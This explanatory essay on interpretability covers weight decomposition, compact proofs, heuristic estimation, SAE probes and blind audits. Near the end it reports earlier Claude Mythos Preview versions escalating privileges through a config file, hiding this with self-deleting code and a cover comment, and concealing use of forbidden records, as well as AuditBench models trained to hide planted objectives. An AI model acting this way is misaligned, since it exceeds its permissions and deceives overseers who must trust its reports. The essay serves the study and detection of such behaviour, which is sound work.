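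W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part of the weight matrix is a rank-one matrix with a direction it reads, v, and a direction it writes, u. It takes a weighted sum of the incoming activation, using the entries of v as weights, and adds that multiple of u to the output. For example, if v is (1, −1) and the activation is (5, 2), the weighted sum is 3. If u is (2, 0, 1), the part then adds (6, 0, 3) to the output. The weight matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

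There are endless ways to write a table as such a sum, and most would be useless as explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore set four requirements:

- The parts must add up to the original weights.
- As few parts as possible should be necessary on any one input.
- The necessary parts must reproduce the model's output whichever of the other parts are present.
- Each part should be as simple as possible.

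A leftover table makes up any difference between the parts and the original weights, so the first requirement holds exactly, and training keeps this table small. For the second requirement, the researchers train another network to read the model's activations and give each part an importance between 0 and 1 at every token. A part with importance 0 should be removable at that token, and training penalises high importance. For the fourth, they add a penalty that is larger for one part needed on half of all tokens than for a pair of parts needed on a quarter each. Without this penalty, a single part could handle two unrelated jobs.

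VPD's third requirement is the unusual one. The model's output must stay the same when the unimportant parts are removed in any combination, and also when they are only partly removed. Researchers often test an explanation by removing everything it leaves out all at once and checking that the output stays the same. This can miss parts that cancel. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score of "her" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both seem unimportant, though the output depends heavily on each. Under VPD's requirement both count as important, because removing only one of them changes the score.

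Thousands of parts have too many combinations to test them all, so during training the researchers draw some at random. They also run an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the combination that damages the output most. Training then adjusts the parts and their importances to withstand the adversary. Earlier versions of the method used only random combinations, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that an adversary could make the resulting models perform worse than chance.

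### How well the parts reproduce the model

The model they decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters. About 28 million of these are in the 24 tables that VPD divides up, and most of the rest turn tokens into activations and back. The researchers allowed up to 38,912 parts, but the decomposition used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of them were necessary for each token.

The table shows how well different selections of parts predicted text. The last column shows what share of its original training the model itself had completed when it reached the same loss.

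| Parts kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Necessary parts, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Necessary parts only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

With only the necessary parts, the model predicts text about as well as it did an eighth of the way through training. That is slightly better than the 10% for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary. The dictionary replaced the activations at only one layer, while VPD replaced nearly all the weights that do the computing. However, the two models differ enormously in size, and Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the measure also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

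The decomposition is much less robust than the third requirement demands. The researchers gave the adversary a fixed number of steps to find the most harmful combination of supposedly unimportant parts, using the same combination on 128 texts at once. They then measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones:

| Adversary's steps | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
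| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The last two figures are worse than the model would score by guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary. So removing only "unimportant" parts can ruin the model completely.

Some of this weakness may be harmless. Suppose a model contains 1,000 circuits that an input doesn't need, and because of superposition each one adds or subtracts 0.01 from some score. Their effects mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.3. If an adversary removes the negative half, the total becomes 5. That effect is real, but it would almost never occur unless someone looked for it. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to list all 1,000 circuits as important, because that would make the explanation much longer and hardly more useful. They say they don't know how much robustness to demand, but they expect that a better decomposition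 could be considerably more robust than this one.

### A stable number of parts

A bigger SAE dictionary often splits one concept into many latents, but VPD seems to avoid this. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many parts available, and the number of parts active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. But the number of latents their transcoders used grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

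To check that the transcoders were splitting features, the researchers looked for latents in a small dictionary that had more than one close match in a larger one. In one type of transcoder, 57% of latents did, compared with 2.7% of VPD's parts.

The third requirement explains the difference. Suppose someone replaced a general rule for plurals with ten special ones, each at full strength and each marked as necessary for a different kind of noun. The output would be right with only the necessary rule switched on. But the other nine would have to be harmless in any combination, and switching them on would make the plural signal up to ten times too strong. The ten rules would also not add up to the original weights.

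This suggests that a model may have a definite number of parts that doesn't grow with more searching, which would help keep an explanation short. But the parts themselves are less definite than their number. When the researchers reran VPD on the same model with a different random start, the average cosine similarity between a part and its best match in the other run was 0.48 for the directions written and 0.52 for the directions read. Unrelated starting points gave about 0.13. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 for one type and 0.61 for another.

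Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. If so, a person could still learn one of them and use it to predict the model. But it would be harder to show that two models share mechanisms, because comparing their parts one by one would reveal differences even between two decompositions of the same model.

### Six parts or 150

The length of an explanation can depend a lot on how it is tested. For example, in the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest parts of the model that would produce this prediction, at first switching off all the others.

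They found six parts. Four form a path that carries the information that the princess is female from the word "princess" to the next position. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely. With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. The same parts also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

The six parts are enough to produce "her" when nothing else is running. But when the researchers let the adversary switch other parts back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. In the full model, many other parts push the output towards different words, and this short, readable account leaves out whatever counteracts them.

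When the search had to find a graph that could withstand the adversary, it kept 150 parts. The probability under attack was 0.443, so even 150 parts were not quite a complete explanation. The researchers describe the two strongest paths through this larger graph, which are nearly the same as the original six parts, and don't try to explain the rest.

Something similar happened when the model had to close an angle bracket. A search without the adversary kept 14 parts, and a search with it kept 158. When all the unimportant parts were off, removing the parts that write the first middle layer's attention output barely changed the prediction. In the original model, removing them cut the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. A researcher who tested only with the unimportant parts off would have concluded that this layer's attention didn't matter.

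These results show that a compact explanation can leave out parts needed to predict what a model will write. Six parts explain well where "her" comes from, but predicting when the model will write something else also requires the competing parts. Including those made the explanation of a single word 25 times as long.

### Combining explanations

A whole-model explanation built from small pieces must stay correct when the pieces are combined. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example where this fails. For every text in a collection, someone could invent a separate set of weights that produces the right output on that text, and mark it as necessary only there. Each text would then have a perfect explanation with one part, but together the explanations would be a lookup table of the collection. They would contain nothing about how the model works and predict nothing about texts outside the collection.

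The requirement about removing parts in any combination rules this out. Suppose the parts in S₁ explain the model's output on one text, and the parts in S₂ explain it on another. If parts that a text doesn't need are harmless whether present or absent, then a model made from both sets should give nearly the right output on both texts. We can then add the parts needed for a third text without spoiling the output on the first two, and so on, until the union covers every kind of input. In principle, this is a way to build a global explanation from local ones, which attribution graphs built from transcoders don't offer.

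Reconstructing the computation this way depends on the parts being robust enough, and the researchers say it's unclear whether theirs are. The number of parts needed also grows as the explanation covers more text. For "The prince lost his crown", the search kept 160 parts, 95 of which had also appeared at the same position in the graph for the princess. Together, the two sentences need 215. Some of the difference may come from the search, which limited the number of parts less strictly for the prince sentence. But the sentences differ by only two words, so a broad range of text would probably soon involve most of the 10,000 parts.

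That total is a limit, but not a prohibitive one for this small model. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label each of 10,000 parts in about eight words, which comes to about 80,000 words, the length of a fairly long book. Nobody knows how the number of parts grows with model size.

### Which length gets shorter

Measured by description length, VPD mostly rewrites the model's weights in a more convenient form. It uses only 205 parts per token, but each part in the attention tables takes 1,536 numbers to state and each part in the feed-forward tables takes 3,840. The 10,000 parts in use therefore take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original tables.

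Bushnaq and colleagues state that they minimise the length of a description of the weights that matter on each token. When they group related parts into larger components, for example, their formula counts the length needed to name the components active on a token, and the size of those components. It leaves out the length of the dictionary that defines the components, because the dictionary is stated only once and its length becomes negligible when spread over enough text. This is sensible for explaining many individual outputs, but the dictionary makes up most of the length of a whole-model explanation.

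The network that assigns the importances also adds to the size of the explanation. It has about 540 million weights, based on the dimensions the researchers list, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A reader could do without it, since experiments on the model could show which parts are necessary. But someone who wanted to predict from a part's label alone when that part would matter would need another way to work out its importance.

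The researchers also note that a short description of the active weights isn't the same as a short description of the computation. They want short descriptions of how the parts interact through the non-linear steps, but say they have no general measure of how simple a part is in that sense. Like Anthropic's attribution graphs, theirs show only how strongly parts influence one another, not by what rule.

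Any two of the 205 parts active on a token could in principle interact, which makes about 21,000 pairs, but there is some reason to hope that few of them do. If a network looks up the location of the Eiffel Tower and adds up months in the same layer, training should favor keeping the two computations apart, because each would otherwise cause errors in the other. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated how often two parts strongly affect the same neurons at the same time, and most pairs scored low. The high scores were mainly within groups of related parts, or came from a few parts that are active almost everywhere. If that pattern holds, a reader could study the groups separately and learn the few general parts once.

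One of the four layers had far more interactions than the others, which the researchers suspect is due to a flaw in that layer's decomposition. They call the investigation very preliminary, and they didn't measure how much any of the interactions affect the model's output.

### Models with fewer connections

A developer can make a model easier to untangle by training it to have fewer connections. In November 2025, OpenAI's researchers described transformers trained with most of their weights forced to exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. To explain how a model does a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, they deleted every part that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and many of their neurons represented recognisable concepts.

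This reduces the number of rules in the model itself. A neuron with 2,000 inputs can depend on about two million pairs of inputs, while one with four inputs can depend on only six. But a model with fewer connections is less capable for its size. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between capability and readable circuits, though the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Frontier models have many thousands of times as many weights. Each circuit also explains only one narrow task, chosen because it has a simple rule.

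The sparse model is separate from any ordinary, dense model a company has already trained, and it has its own circuits. OpenAI's researchers had early results on linking the two so that a sparse model could help explain a dense one. How useful this is depends on whether separately trained models carry out a task in the same way.

### Whether models share algorithms

Two models could represent the same features but combine them by different rules. To test for this directly, researchers would have to work out both models' algorithms and compare them, which takes a lot of work even for a simple task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require describing either algorithm.

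Sun and Toneva's test starts from the idea that many different networks can carry out the same algorithm. For each of two models, they produce variants by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a variant's representations are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, each outcome should occur about half the time, giving a congruity score of 1. The score falls to 0.5 if variants of the same model are closer three quarters of the time, and to 0 if they always are.

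Sun and Toneva first tried it on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They implemented six procedures for this task as transformers and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Four of the procedures sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, and the other two count how often each number occurs.

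Networks that used the same procedure had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.01 between a sorting network and a counting network, although they gave nearly the same answers, and 0.43 between networks that sorted in different ways. So networks can have partly similar representations while using different procedures, at least when the procedures are of the same broad type.

Sun and Toneva then turned to real language models and a task that earlier researchers had studied in detail. The model should complete "When Tom and Anna arrived, Tom gave the book to" with "Anna". The earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit, and that the Pythia models share a different one. The congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

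This is evidence against the strongest hope for convergence. GPT-2 and Pythia are both transformers trained to predict English text, and the task has an obvious rule, but the two families seem to have learned different ways of carrying it out. A low score means that their representations differ more than those of variants of a single model do, not that they are dissimilar in absolute terms. Two models can therefore do well on the usual similarity measures and still fail this test, in which case an explanation of one model's mechanism wouldn't apply to the other.

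Scores between the extremes are hard to interpret. Two of the pairings between GPT-2 and Pythia scored noticeably higher than the rest, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why. They also compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it names a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48, slightly higher than for two ways of sorting a list. Few people would say that predicting text and naming parts of speech use half the same algorithm. The test also needs a list of the components that matter for the task, so someone must locate the circuit first.

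Results are more encouraging within a model family. Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters appear to use the same algorithm for the task with the names, so a researcher could study the smallest and apply the result to the largest. This could save a lot of work, since circuits are much harder to find in large models. But in the earlier study of Pythia, the larger models used more components to carry out the algorithm. A full account of how the weights implement it would therefore be longer for a larger model, even though the algorithm itself could be described just as briefly.

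## What formal proofs on small models show about small remainders

Even if two models use the same algorithm, a description of that algorithm may leave out things that affect their answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such omissions by turning explanations of very small models into mathematical proofs about their accuracy. Researchers can measure an explanation's compactness by counting the steps in its proof, and its completeness by checking how much accuracy the proof guarantees.

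### One algorithm in 151 models

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had a single attention layer, no feed-forward layers and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

The researchers worked out the mechanism in one model, then confirmed it by measurement in the rest. The model gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the list 12, 50, 49, 20, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention, the 49 gets 23%, and the other two get almost none. The model's output is a blend in those proportions, so its top answer is 50.

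Little else in the models matters. The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number, which the model attends from, and a column for each number it might attend to. One pattern in this table, in which scores rise steadily from left to right in every row, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. When the researchers deleted the part of attention that depends on a number's position in the list, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and lists made up only of such numbers are about 0.01% of all lists.

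The models converged almost completely on an algorithm that a person can state in one sentence. They had the same architecture and task, but *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers have seen networks trained alike implement different algorithms.

### How an explanation becomes a proof

Gross and colleagues set out to prove statements such as "this model is right on at least 95% of lists". Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights of any model with this architecture never gives a number above that model's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for a particular model. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

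Convergence helps only with the argument, which works for all 151 models. Each model still needs its own calculation, because a small difference in its weights might make it fail where the others succeed.

Proof length also differs from description length. The rule "attend to the largest number and copy it" takes very few bits to state, but most of the proof goes into checking that nothing else in the model overrides it.

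The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) lists and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Suppose the model is right on every list that ends in 30, has 50 as its largest number, and otherwise contains only 10s or only 20s. Then it must also be right on the list 10, 50, 20, 30, because a mix of 10s and 20s can't distort the output more than the worse of the two does alone. The proof therefore needs to check only combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other number. There are at most 64³ of these, so Gross and colleagues call the proof cubic.

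Sub-cubic proofs use only two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for everything else. This method, which the researchers call a pessimal ablation, sets the parts that an explanation leaves out to the values that do the most damage, instead of deleting them. The adversary that Bushnaq and colleagues used against their decomposition worked similarly, but it relied on a search, which can miss the worst case that a valid proof has to cover.

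Assuming the worst of each part of a model separately can overestimate the worst case for the whole model. For example, one part might add 10 to the right answer's score when the largest number is even and subtract 10 when it is odd, while another part does the opposite. The two always cancel, but a proof that takes the worst of each must allow for a 20-point drop in the score. Gross and colleagues reduce this overestimate by separating out the predictable portion of one part and combining it with the other part before looking for the worst case. They call this the mean+diff trick.

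### What shorter proofs give up

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, and the table gives average results for some of them. A low-rank proof replaces a matrix with its one or two strongest patterns and puts a limit on the error. The direct path is the route from the last number to the output that skips attention.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
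| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Low-rank attention, quicker error limit | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path, simplest error limit | 2²¹ | 0.000003 | 2¹³ |

Understanding the model helps greatly at first. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computing as training GPT-3 did, while the cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88% accuracy.

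After that, the guarantee weakens quickly. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points. The last proof in the table guarantees a right answer on only about 57 of the 17 million lists. The models are right 99.92% of the time, so nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from lists that the models get right but where the proof doesn't guarantee a right answer.

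The last column shows the unexplained dimensionality, the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right about its structure. Brute force explains nothing, so it needs a score for each of 64 possible answers on each of 17 million lists, or about a billion numbers. The low-rank attention proofs need about 4,000, which is still half the number of weights in the model. One reason is that Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to check the copying step, so the proofs have to go through its table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, even though a person can describe the step in one word.

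Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave weaker guarantees, because the understanding was used to shorten the proofs, and shorter proofs discard more. Among proofs of the same kind, better understanding strengthened the guarantees. The mean+diff trick doubled the guarantee of the sub-cubic proof with about the same number of operations. The low-rank attention proofs also gave stronger guarantees when the main attention pattern was more dominant and the explanation was therefore more faithful to the model.

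### How small errors compound

The attention table is the product of four smaller tables of weights. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each, and what remained looked like noise. In the model they studied most closely, multiplying these remainders together gave scores that differed by less than 2 within any row. Increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 7, so these differences are too small to give 49 a higher score than 50.

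But a shorter proof has to avoid multiplying out the tables. If it instead finds a limit for the noise in each table and multiplies the four limits together, it can rule out only differences above 43, and a difference that large could confuse numbers six apart. Using a kind of limit that takes less computation raises the 43 to 2,732, which is more than the whole range of scores from 0 to 63.

These limits are so high because they assume the noise in each table lines up with the noise in the next in the most damaging way. The noise doesn't line up this way, but nobody knows a short reason why. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They found a method that lowered the limit to 5.7 without multiplying out all four tables. A quicker version gave a limit of 97, and proofs that used it guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.3.

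All of this happens within one layer, but in a deep network each layer also passes its errors on to the next. Suppose an explanation of a 60-layer model is off by 5% at each layer. If every error makes the next one worse, the total grows by a factor of 1.05⁶⁰, or about 19. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their typical total is 5% × √60, or about 39%. To keep the total to 39% even in the worst case, the error at each layer would have to be about 0.55%, about a ninth as large. Even 5% is optimistic, because it corresponds to an FVU of 0.0025, far below what the dictionaries for large language models leave unexplained.

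### Arguments about typical cases

One could object that a worst-case proof is too strict a standard. All the air in a room could in principle gather in one corner, but people enter the room without proof that it won't. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about typical cases, in which one assumes that quantities are independent until someone points out why they aren't.

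The Alignment Research Center, which funded their study, is developing this alternative. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million samples in total, while observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

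If the three conditions in this example always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, so a heuristic argument gives no guarantee. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview from 2026, argues that when independence fails, some structure explains the failure, and that adding this structure to the argument would correct the estimate. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't include a method for finding the structure.

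Wu, Lecomte and colleagues made the idea work for networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network made only of feed-forward layers. The researchers estimated its average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it. They started from the known distribution of the inputs and calculated how the activations are distributed at each layer. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after a ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. They tracked means, correlations between neurons and, in more detailed versions, how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

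In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the squared error of the paper's best methods was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computing. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the methods did worse than sampling. Depth is therefore still a problem, although the paper's theory implies that the methods would beat sampling at any fixed depth if the network were wide enough.

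The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples, its error was below 30% for events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs. That many samples would probably include no such event, so sampling would usually give an estimate of zero. If the method worked for trained models, it could detect rare behaviour that average loss hides.

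But the method doesn't yet work for trained models. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the method ignores specific, complicated departures from a bell curve, which training can make important. The researchers hope to supply this missing structure as "advice" built up by watching the model train. In 2025 they reported substantial progress, but no full solution, on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. The 2026 overview says that they don't fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. They have meanwhile moved to simpler networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by the center's Jacob Hilton, says that methods that look inside a model beat simple sampling in earlier work, before the team turned to random MLPs to develop the theory.

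In theory, it could also be infeasible to read a model's structure from its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless. This is one reason the Alignment Research Center wants to watch the training itself.

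Even complete success might not produce an explanation that is compact or that people can read. *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be about as long as the network's list of weights and says it may be just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm would use it. Such an explanation would still be valuable for safety.

### From four numbers to a frontier model

An explanation with a weak guarantee can still be useful. The prediction that one of these small models will output the largest number is right for 99.92% of lists, even if a short proof can guarantee only 70%. But a person could make that prediction just from knowing the task. Looking inside the model matters most when nobody knows the rule in advance or when rare exceptions are important. The short proofs can't rule out such exceptions.

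Someone may also find a proof of the same length that guarantees more than 70%. Gross and colleagues measure how well they understand a model by the quality of the proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared four methods of explaining networks and judged compact proofs promising, though Jaburi had contributed part of a proof to the original study. They describe a case in which two research teams gave incompatible but seemingly valid explanations of what appeared to be the same model. One way to choose between the explanations would be to check which supports the better proof.

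This measure is hard to extend to a chatbot, because a proof of accuracy needs a formal definition of a right answer and of the inputs the model will receive. Nobody has either for open-ended conversation. The small models were also unusually easy to explain, in that they had no feed-forward layers, where much of a language model's knowledge may be stored, and no large collection of arbitrary facts to learn. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach will work for larger models, and that the answer depends largely on whether interpretability itself will work for them.

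The specific limit of 70% on what a short proof can guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to a frontier model. The underlying problem probably does, because remainders that did almost no harm in practice removed most of the proof's strength. If the remainder in a language model is also mostly noise, typical-case arguments like those of Wu and colleagues might eventually average over it, and a short account of the rest could be enough. But replacing GPT-4's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction made its predictions much worse, so at least some of what the dictionary missed was useful. If that part consists of very many rare features, an argument that treats it as noise would be wrong about the inputs where those features matter.

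## What incomplete explanations have achieved in practice

An explanation that leaves out many rare features can still be good enough for some jobs. Under the looser standard that Sharkey and colleagues allow, it only has to serve a practical goal, and some goals involve more of the model than others. A developer who wants to filter out dangerous requests needs one signal that separates them from harmless ones. An engineer who wants to find out why a model deleted a file needs to explain one episode. But a developer who wants to promise that a model will never deceive its users needs to know something about everything the model might do.

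### Presence and absence

A researcher can show that a model contains a mechanism for deception without explaining the rest of the model. They only have to find the mechanism, describe it correctly and confirm that it affects the model's behaviour. To show that no such mechanism exists, however, they have to rule one out everywhere in the model, including in the residual and among the rare features missing from the dictionary.

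Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a deceptive mechanism. The auditor's tool detects half of such mechanisms and raises a false alarm on 1% of the models that have none. An alarm raises the probability from 10% to 85%, but the absence of an alarm lowers it only to about 5%. The tool would have to detect about 99% of deceptive mechanisms for the absence of an alarm to lower the probability to 0.1%.

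Nobody knows this percentage for a frontier model, and explained variance is a poor guide to it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of four types of SAE on artificial data whose true features were known. Three explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the company's report on the new model and its safety tests) contains a real example of each kind of claim. Both examples come from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic didn't observe the same behaviour in the final version.

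In one episode, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with extra privileges by inserting it into a configuration file, and it designed the code to delete itself afterwards. The model added a comment giving an innocent reason for the deletion, but features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active as it wrote the code. This is evidence that the model represented concealment, and it does not depend on understanding the rest of the model.

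The evidence depends on what the features mean. Anthropic artificially strengthened another feature, for unsafe and risky code. In some settings, strengthening it moderately made the model more likely to misbehave, while strengthening it further made the model refuse. Activity in a feature like this may therefore be evidence that a model recognises an action as wrong, but not that it intends to take it.

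In the other episode, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It then submitted the answer without disclosing how it got it, and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reports that "no concerning features were active" when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the model saw the answer by accident.

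That is a claim of absence, so it depends on what the SAE could have missed. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, reports that the SAE covered a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The result would have looked the same if the model had represented an intention to cheat at another layer or through a feature missing from the dictionary. Anthropic's reading is still plausible, because the model was working on an unrelated problem and the claim concerns only one search. Concluding that the model never cheats on purpose would require far more evidence.

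### Recognising harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were better than simpler tools at recognising prompts from users who want help causing harm. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to stop a model from refusing) to some harmful prompts, and put dangerous-looking text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count the words in it. They used another 3,850 prompts to test whether the methods still worked on datasets, jailbreaks and innocent requests that hadn't appeared in training.

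The simple method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, with weights learned from labelled examples. It scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where the score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

No single SAE latent could separate even the training prompts well. A probe that used about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt, but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected it to do better than the linear probe there, because a few meaningful latents should give a probe less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

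Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the true activation, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt. On unfamiliar ones, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with one trained further on chat data.

The method that worked best used a single direction, which explains almost nothing else about the model, and it didn't need a dictionary of features. But somebody has to know what to look for and label examples of it, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might reveal a problem that nobody has thought of.

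Other comparisons gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets and rarely found an advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they found a stronger baseline. Smith and colleagues also mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

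The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. A latent for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that methods without SAEs could also detect such flaws.

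Features shared across models could also be useful here. Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE can come from a different model than the one someone wants to probe, because the flaw is in the data. A researcher could use Gemma's SAEs to check a dataset for probing a larger model that has no SAEs. But this requires only that Gemma can detect the pattern, and the pattern in their example is common and simple.

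### Finding planted behaviours

A harder test is a blind audit, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to identify it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. This is good evidence that auditors can find a planted objective without explaining the whole model. But four attempts on one model can't show how much interpretability tools contribute in general, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

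Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to audit. Starting from Llama 3.3 70B, they planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests, and false claims to have solved impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through made-up documents about the model, and then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

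The agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied text completions | 58.0% |
| Many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
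| Many answers with a chosen opening | 51.6% |
| Strengthening a direction for honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used an additional language model to generate varied inputs, without examining the audited model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped most on models trained with documents and the weaker method of training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with the stronger method. The honesty direction did harm partly because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent pursued false leads.

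SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they made a large difference in one case. One model's responses were sceptical of AI regulation when they discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs without extra tools and in eight of 16 with SAE features. A few relevant features, for AI governance and criticism of government, were enough to lead it to the right questions. Other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in up to 15 of 16 runs.

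Readable SAE labels were useful only to an auditor who could turn them into hypotheses. Sometimes the SAE found the right features but the agent did not use them. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the behaviour.

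Another model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that use activations helped the agent find this. One likely reason is that the SAE tool examined activations on 50 generic prompts, which may never activate a mechanism that depends on a rare trigger. Simulating users worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs because the model produced users who claimed to be from Anthropic.

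Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark tests only claims that a behaviour is present. Even with the best tool, the agent missed it in 42% of runs, so it would be risky to conclude from a failed search that a model has no such behaviour.

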